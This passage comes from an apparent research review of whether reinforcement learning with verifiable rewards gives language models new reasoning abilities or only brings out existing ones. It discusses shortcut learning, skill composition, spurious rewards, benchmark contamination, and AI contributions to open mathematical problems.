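The network trained by rejection fine-tuning tried many shortcuts, so a lack of experimentation does not explain the difference. Most of those shortcuts broke the rules. Because the reward ignores the intermediate steps, a successful answer can contain an invalid shortcut, and rejection fine-tuning then teaches the network to copy it.

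GRPO also takes the failures into account. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and some shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

GRPO therefore encourages a shortcut only if it is more common among the successes than among the failures. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the term in brackets is 1/2 − 1, so training discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, half of which contain the shortcut. This account simplifies the real update, and with unlimited samples and very small updates the two methods would push the network in the same direction.

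### What pretraining had to supply

The shortcuts depended on the pretraining data, even though the data did not contain any of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with different weights on contractions. If the current string allows three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 25% chance of being the next step, and a weight of 4 gives it a 57% chance. Higher weights produce more contractions and longer runs of consecutive contractions.

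Networks pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed shortcuts. With higher weights, shortcuts came earlier and in greater numbers. To test whether the number of contractions mattered or their arrangement, another dataset was made with about as many contractions as the data with a weight of 2, but fewer of them in a row. A network trained on it behaved much like one trained with a weight of 1. It had seen enough contractions but too few in a row, and consecutive contractions are the pattern that reinforcement learning later compressed.

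A network can have learned every rule and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Testing each skill separately would not have distinguished it from a good one.

### The same experiment with a language model

To see whether this happens outside a toy language, Abdulsalam and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. For example, B XOR B is always false, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. They replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens so that the model could not just apply what it had already learned about them. They taught it by example to eliminate one operation at a time, then trained it with GRPO under a limit of 128 tokens.

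Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved those with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved within 16 attempts 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at the four longer levels. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

The model also applied the shortcuts to new variables. The training problems required two shortcuts, and the model used them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they applied. A third, X OR (Y XOR Y) = X, was never necessary in training, but the model used it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a fourth, (X AND Y) OR X = X, in the 11 circuits where it would have helped. The third resembles the trained shortcuts because all three remove a part whose value is constant, while the fourth works differently. The model learned something more general than a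 list of strings, but it did not generalize far.

A weakness of the comparison is that the examples had just taught Qwen3-4B to eliminate one operation at a time, which may have suppressed an existing tendency to skip steps. GRPO might then have partly restored an old ability. The experiment with the artificial language rules this out, because its network had no other training.

### Learning to combine skills

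Lifan Yuan and colleagues had already made a similar claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They trained a language model on artificial tasks that require applying one operation to the result of another, and reported that reinforcement learning taught it to combine skills it already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues count this work as evidence for behaviour that a base model does not show even under extensive sampling. But they object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may have learned from its training text how to combine operations.

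*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan's. It applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five small problems in modular arithmetic. The model improved a great deal if it had first imitated some worked solutions to chains of two, but not at all if it had seen only single problems, even though it had all of the separate skills. The zero-advantage problem could explain this. A model that can't link even two problems will almost never complete a chain of three, so there may have been too few successes to learn from.

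Models do not always combine skills they learned separately, either. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, trained models on each skill in a pair separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Wang and colleagues' models did go from single operations to chains of five, but they were working with algebraic expressions, which show which operations to perform and in what order. In the *OMEGA* problems, the model has to work out how the two skills fit together, and practising each one separately gives it no experience of that.

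Models learn to combine skills better when they train on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After training on these pairs, models did better on chains of three problems than after training on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Average accuracy can't show whether the starting models would have solved the chains with more attempts, but it does show that combining skills is partly a separate skill that models have to learn.

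Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked models as they learned the number game Countdown. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and they remained weak at expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. They did generalise to larger sets of numbers and to expression shapes not seen in training.

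### Longer training and harder problems

If new strategies appear as late in training as they did in the artificial language, short experiments could miss them. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed ProRL, say that long training enabled their model to solve problems that its starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. This is plausible because a longer run gives rare successes more chances to occur and gives the model time to build on them. But the claim that the starting model could not solve these problems depends heavily on how many times it was sampled, as the AceReason-Nemotron problems showed.

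Cai and colleagues chose training problems according to what the model could currently do. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how long the first success takes. A stronger model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the weaker model can solve. The weaker model learns to imitate these solutions, which makes a first success on similar problems more likely, and then trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

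They tested this on five models, using the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

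The gain is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because the model also learned from written solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can widen the range of problems a model solves, and Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the written solutions without the GRPO stage. Twenty to 43 examples per round is very little distillation, but a single training problem has been enough to improve some Qwen models considerably.

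The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each and 23.3% with 256 attempts each. Random guessing would solve 23% in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues, who tested power sampling on the same model, measured 20% with a single attempt. Differences in the prompt or the permitted answer length could explain the lower scores that Cai and colleagues report. If so, some of the 226 problems may already have been within the starting models' ability.

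### Agents that search for information

In some tasks, the result of one action determines the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, an AI agent may have to look up the film and then search for the director's name. If it can search only once, more attempts may not help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of tool use.

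Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and compared it with the untrained model, allowing each 64 attempts of up to five rounds. In the key category, 100 questions of the film-director type, the untrained model answered 77 at least once and the trained model answered 81. The untrained model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model overtook it and its lead grew with more attempts. On mathematics problems, the pass@k curves cross in the opposite direction. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

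The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. After training, the model solved five questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved. If training had made no real difference, each of these six changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 14 times in 64, a p-value of about 0.22.

Zhai and colleagues also say that the expansion is specific to questions that need one search to build on another. But on 100 questions that needed two independent searches, the model again gained five questions and lost one after training. Together, the two categories show 10 gains and 2 losses, with a p-value of about 0.04, which is more suggestive than either category alone. However, these results come from one training run, and a version of the model saved 150 steps before the end was ahead of the untrained model by only one question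 in each category.

The paper's analysis of the mechanism suggests that reinforcement learning released existing abilities as much as it added new ones. Training shifted probability among the agent's existing strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". The evidence is stronger that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation. A model that learned from expert searches on the same 200 training problems answered 73 of the key questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

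### The parts and the combination

These results and the crossing pass@k curves may reflect the same process on tasks of different lengths. The table extends the example from Wang and colleagues, in which training raises each step's success rate from 30% to 70%. It assumes that the steps are independent and the model knows their order.

| Steps | Success before training | Success after training | Before training, 1,024 attempts | After training, 1,024 attempts |
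|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 49% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 0.6% | Nearly 100% |

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same change in a model, depending on which task they test. Those who test the two-step task will find that the base model catches up and conclude that training released an existing ability, while those who test the ten-step task will find that the base model almost never succeeds and conclude that training added a new one.

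The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but right afterward. The model could already solve each of the 29 within 64 attempts before that training. Such problems take only a few steps, whereas the strongest evidence for new abilities comes from the artificial language, where success required chaining many contractions and compressing some of them.

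On this reading, the base model had the parts but could not combine them reliably. In the terms used earlier, each step might be promptable, while the whole task is trainable but not findable with any practical number of samples. People disagree about whether the ability was latent or new because some are thinking of the steps and others of the whole task.

The arithmetic doesn't account for choosing which steps to combine, and the base model seems to need some earlier exposure to combined steps to do this. In *Select and Improve*, the model first needed examples of two-step chains. In the artificial language, pretraining had to include runs of contractions. A model that can perform every step but has no tendency to combine them may never produce the first success that reinforcement learning needs.

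### What AlphaZero shows

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the usual example of reinforcement learning that creates ability. It learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its network started with random parameters, so it had no existing skill for training to bring out and could at first have played well only by chance.

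AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model already has. It doesn't show that RLVR adds abilities to language models, because its training avoided the zero-advantage problem. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so even a beginner wins some games and loses others. A hard mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's skill in this way. AlphaZero could also use the exact rules of the game to search through possible continuations, which gave it better moves to learn from than its network would have chosen alone.

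Yuan and Xie also note that a player can choose a move by looking at the current board, whereas a language model usually works from a growing record of everything it has written. They illustrate the disadvantage with a combination lock that requires ten correct choices in a row and returns to the start after any mistake. A small network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a similar network that received only its past choices had not learned it after 800,000.

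They then trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it either the usual record of past moves or the current state of the puzzle. With the record of moves, the model solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes into place, and 0.2% of Futoshiki puzzles, which involve filling a grid with numbers. With the current state, it solved 76.1% and 75.0%. The difference was small on Sudoku, where it solved 92.3% with the record of moves and 97.1% with the current state.

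Changing what the model received during training and use removed most of the gap, which suggests that the near-zero scores were not the limit of the base model's ability. The gain depended on an accurate description of the current position, which is easy to define for a puzzle. Yuan and Xie suggest that the equivalent in a mathematical proof would be the set of lemmas established so far. Keeping that set correct would require a reliable check on each new lemma.

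## Did the reasoning come from human text or from training data made for reasoning?

Reinforcement learning builds on skills and habits that the base model already has. Forecasts based on pretraining loss assume that models acquire these by predicting ordinary human text, but the web data used to train a base model released in 2025 includes years of chatbot output, and its mid-training data may include millions of worked solutions, some written by reasoning models. If those solutions taught the model to check its work and start again, then the ability came from an earlier round of reinforcement learning on a different model, and the new round only elicits it. Finding the ability in such a model therefore doesn't show that ordinary human text was enough to create it.

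### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on the number game Countdown using identical reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

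The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. After priming with examples of backtracking, Llama gained as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen did. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct ones. Priming with equally long chains of meaningless placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so longer output alone did not explain the improvement.

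The priming examples came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this experiment can't show that human text supplies the habits. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They selected one set of documents rich in the four habits and another almost without them, then used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. Llama caught up with the smaller Qwen model after training on the rich set but improved little after training on the other.

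Qwen rewrote both sets, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the difference. The habits seem to appear sparsely in human mathematical writing, and a small, concentrated amount was enough. But Qwen may have spelled them out more clearly than the original writers did, and only repeating the experiment without rewriting could rule that out.

### Changing the outcome with mid-training

Countdown requires little mathematical knowledge. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Llama needed far more preparation for competition problems. They trained the same two models with GRPO on problems from MATH. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and better, but Llama learned to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

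They then put Llama through mid-training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before reinforcement learning. One collection of pages led to large gains after reinforcement learning, and another to hardly any. Adding long chains of thought raised the final scores further but made the training unstable, so they had to increase the permitted answer length in stages.

Their full recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion with a larger share of worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the resulting 3-billion-parameter model matched Qwen2.5-3B. Mid-training can turn a poor starting point into a good one. But 30% of that model's second-stage data was long chains of thought, at least half of them from a collection distilled from DeepSeek's models. A Llama model had also cleaned up the web pages. Wang and colleagues list as future work a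 base model that responds well to reinforcement learning without such distillation.

The first stage, which contained only a little synthetic data, raised the base model's MATH500 score from 7.4% to 22.4%, and the second stage added only 3.4 points. However, scores before reinforcement learning don't reliably predict scores after it. In a separate run, models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training did about equally well as base models, but the model with 100 billion did better after reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on logic puzzles, where the strongest mid-trained model before reinforcement learning was not the strongest after it.

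### Rewards without information

If Qwen's base models already contain useful habits, even a bad training signal might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500, and rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding attempts at random by 21.4. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the spurious rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

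The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, so they may have been close to the truth, and an attempt could match one only if it presented its answer properly. The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because they should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the attempt.

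Suppose clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 50% can then move freely between 40% and 60%. If it drifts above 60%, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so random rewards push it back down. Random rewards also push it back up if it falls below 40%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at 85% in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Its upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect, and it pushes the probability up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the scores rose or fell by chance.

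In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the likely behaviours was writing Python code, which appeared in 65% of its answers even though it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this would have added about 10 percentage points to its accuracy, roughly half of the gain. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model also did better with code, but the models outside that series either wrote no code or did worse when they wrote it.

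A prompt alone can produce much of the same improvement as reinforcement learning. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the task. If an irrelevant prompt helps a model this much, its starting score was artificially low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

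The effect of such cues may depend on the training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies how one or two opening tokens can make a base model reason, and how ordinary openings acquire this effect from associations in the data. "Alright" may have helped Qwen3-4B so much because the model had mainly seen that word at the start of other models' reasoning. If so, the same cue would do little for a model trained only on human text.

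### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen improved with random rewards simply because it had seen the test problems during training. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
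| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of these incomplete MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On incomplete problems from LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen got only 2% right. This is strong evidence that the older tests were in Qwen's training data.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results, taking them past its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH500. *Spurious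 Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 paper, similarly hypothesises that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

The arithmetic experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Random rewards can only strengthen a habit that is already common, and a habit that helps on competition problems may be useless for long calculations with decimals, so a model that had memorised nothing could show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this debate, treats the question as open, partly because other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

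In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo 2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the "problems" it trained on were strings of random tokens. The gain depended on keeping an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The training contained no problems the model could recall and no feedback about correctness, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Part of it may have come simply from presenting answers in the requested format.

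### Which conclusions from Qwen hold up

Much of the evidence that a small intervention can release reasoning comes from Qwen models. This reliance on Qwen casts the most doubt on results about how small the intervention can be. When Shao and colleagues trained other model families on a single problem, it often brought no gain. The success of training on one problem, or of training only a few parameters, is therefore evidence about models with Qwen's kind of preparation rather than a general fact about text prediction.

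The finding that base models catch up with trained ones over many attempts is more secure. Yue and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME but could complete the text of only four from memory. Word-for-word recall is a strict test of memorization, and the model may have partly memorized other problems, so 23 could still be too high. But base models also caught up in programming. Contamination makes the base model's range look wider than it is, but there is little reason to think it explains the whole effect.

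On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate, which suggests that it was learning more than a preference for Python. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen can arise without any real improvement in ability. A Qwen model's gain on MATH500 is weak evidence of such improvement unless the gain also appears on a newer test and in another model family.

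### Controlling everything the model reads

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. A program chose quantities and the operations linking them, then turned them into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were correct.

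The base model learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on such problems but not its pass@128, which was already close to the maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. This fits the view that researchers reach different conclusions about reinforcement learning because they test tasks of different difficulty.

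Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting. Pretraining included only the simplest problems in that setting, with two operations each, while problems in the first setting ranged up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the simple problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skill did not carry over to the second setting, even after reinforcement learning. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

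Total pretraining was fixed at 10 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the 1% share matters or the roughly 100 million tokens it represents. If the number of tokens matters, a human-text corpus of 10 trillion tokens could contain enough examples of even rare habits, such as writing out a failed attempt, since 100 million tokens is only 0.001% of it, but if the share matters, these habits may be too rare.

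Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The mid-training used solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the original range. On the hardest problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Giving reinforcement learning a larger share helped most on the hardest problems, while giving mid-training a larger share produced the best single-attempt results on slightly easier ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly proposes that mid-training supplies missing basic skills and reinforcement learning combines and strengthens them.

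A larger study suggests that general pretraining matters as well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study the whole training process, then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics. Versions of this model with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher scores. This gives some support to forecasts that connect pretraining to later ability. But the versions with longer pretraining had also read more mathematics, so the result doesn't show that getting better at predicting all kinds of text would have the same effect.

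### What a clean test would require

In 2022, before chatbots had filled the web with worked solutions, Google's PaLM could solve more than half of the GSM8K problems when its prompt included examples of reasoning. Text written by people, including code, was apparently enough for a model to learn to reason over a few steps. It remains uncertain whether such text is also enough for a model to learn to spend thousands of tokens trying, checking and starting again.

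A clean test would compare two base models of the same size and amount of training. The first would be trained on documented data that contains no model-written reasoning, and the second would have such reasoning in place of some of the human text. Researchers would give both a long, modern run of RLVR, without first training them on another model's solutions, and test them on problems newer than their data. If the two models reached similar scores, the model-written reasoning would have saved time at most. If only the second model improved, human text would look insufficient at that scale. Measuring pass@k before and after RLVR would help show whether the first model lacked the ability or just rarely used it.

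Older open models have cleaner data but may be too weak. The Pythia models were trained on text released in 2020, well before ChatGPT. But they failed every programming problem in 10,000 attempts, so RLVR on such problems would have no successes to reinforce. A negative result could be due to their size and the small amount of code in their training data as much as to the absence of model-written reasoning.

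OLMo is a more practical candidate because its developers publish the training data, so researchers can search it for model-written solutions. They would then have to filter those out and repeat at least the late stages of pretraining, where developers tend to concentrate such material.

A stricter option is to train a model only on text from before a historical date, such as 1930. That model could not have learned from chatbots or memorised a modern benchmark. But it would have much less text to learn from, with many scanning errors and no computer code, so failure would again be hard to interpret. Researchers would also have to teach it to answer questions without using examples from a modern model, because those would bring back the contamination. If it did learn to reason under RLVR, they could go beyond exam problems and test it on questions that scientists answered only after 1930.

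## Do results on checkable problems carry over to research?

Nearly all the evidence about RLVR comes from problems like those on an exam, where somebody has already decided that the question is worth asking and already knows the answer. Researchers have to choose their questions and work without an answer key, as scientists in 1930 did with questions that were answered only later. Whether the evidence carries over to research therefore depends on how much of research a checker can mark.

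### The parts of a research project

| Part | Does a checker exist? | Does RLVR train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No. Importance becomes clear slowly, and experts disagree about it | Not directly, because developers supply the questions |
| Finding an approach | Only indirectly, when a checker can mark the finished answer | Yes, if good approaches sometimes lead to an accepted answer |
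| Carrying out long work | Often: tests for programs, proof assistants for formal proofs, scores for some experiments | Yes |
| Judging the result | For the correctness of programs and formal proofs, but not for importance, originality or what an experiment shows | Partly, when checking its own work helps the model reach accepted answers |

Choosing a question and answering it overlap. A mathematician working on a long proof keeps choosing smaller statements, called lemmas, to prove along the way. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that finding the right lemmas is often much harder for him than proving them (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). RLVR can reward a good choice of lemma, because a good choice makes an accepted proof more likely, but it has no similar way to reward a good choice of theorem.

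Even correctness takes a lot of work to judge when a proof is written in ordinary language. First Proof is a set of research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In First Proof's second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million marked attempts, far too many for experts to review this way.

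### Search with an evaluator

A language model helped find a new mathematical result before reasoning models existed. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a program that scored its output. One of the problems it worked on was finding the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of grid points with no three on a line. Each coordinate of the grid has three possible values, and lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

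The model wrote only a function that assigns a priority to each point. The researchers supplied a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The evaluator ran each function, discarded those that failed, and scored the rest by the size of the resulting set. High-scoring functions then went into later prompts as examples to improve on. A run used on the order of a million samples, and the model's parameters never changed.

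The evaluator scored sets of 496 points or fewer as well as larger ones, so each improvement could become the starting point for the next, much as a checker that marks every step makes the 20-step task manageable. If it had accepted only the larger sets, the search would have had nothing to build on until it had already succeeded. So although the search used a million samples, the model's chance of producing the winning function in a single attempt from the original prompt was probably far lower than one in a million.

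FunSearch is good evidence that a model without reasoning training can contribute to a new result. (The model, Codey, was not strictly a base model, because Google had given it extra training on code.) But people chose the problem and designed most of the approach, and the evaluator did all the scoring.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, also alternates between proposals and automatic scoring. It can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples rather than about a million. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems for automatically verifiable tasks, with reported improvements in mathematics and computing. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, which Google had trained extensively after pretraining. It may therefore need fewer samples because of better pretraining, this later training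 or a better search.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

FunSearch needs a solution that a program can score, such as a set of points. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems in mathematics instead require a proof of a general statement. Their benchmark, made with the research organisation Epoch AI, handles these problems with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

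Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture to prove it or its negation in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A separate program checked that the proof addressed the exact statement and used no extra assumptions. The systems had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

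A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table combines these attempts with the official run.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
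| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 in total |

Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time it tried, so these successes were not luck. Conjecture 74 concerns infinite networks that are close to having a particularly simple structure. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of example existed, and Astra proved that it does not. Its cheapest disproof cost $47.

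The failures are less conclusive. Even if Astra's average success rate on the 56 unsolved conjectures were 1.7% per attempt, it would have up to a 5% chance of failing all 172 attempts. Requiring proofs in Lean may also understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then exhaust its budget translating it. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

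By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by both mathematicians and AI systems. Many of the solutions came from a large set of results that OpenAI had published earlier that month.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from a model it had not made public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If so, the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it received, not counting any solutions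 OpenAI left out.

The claims range from narrow results to famous questions. The best known concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of that region.

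Only some of these results are known to be correct. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, and in late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described more than half of the results as lacking formal verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

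A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the rules, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the problem. For the zeta result this is fairly easy, because the statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. It was harder for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, which the company released in September. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

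Lean also can't check originality. After OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof can also be valid without being useful to anyone. One mathematician could not follow a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

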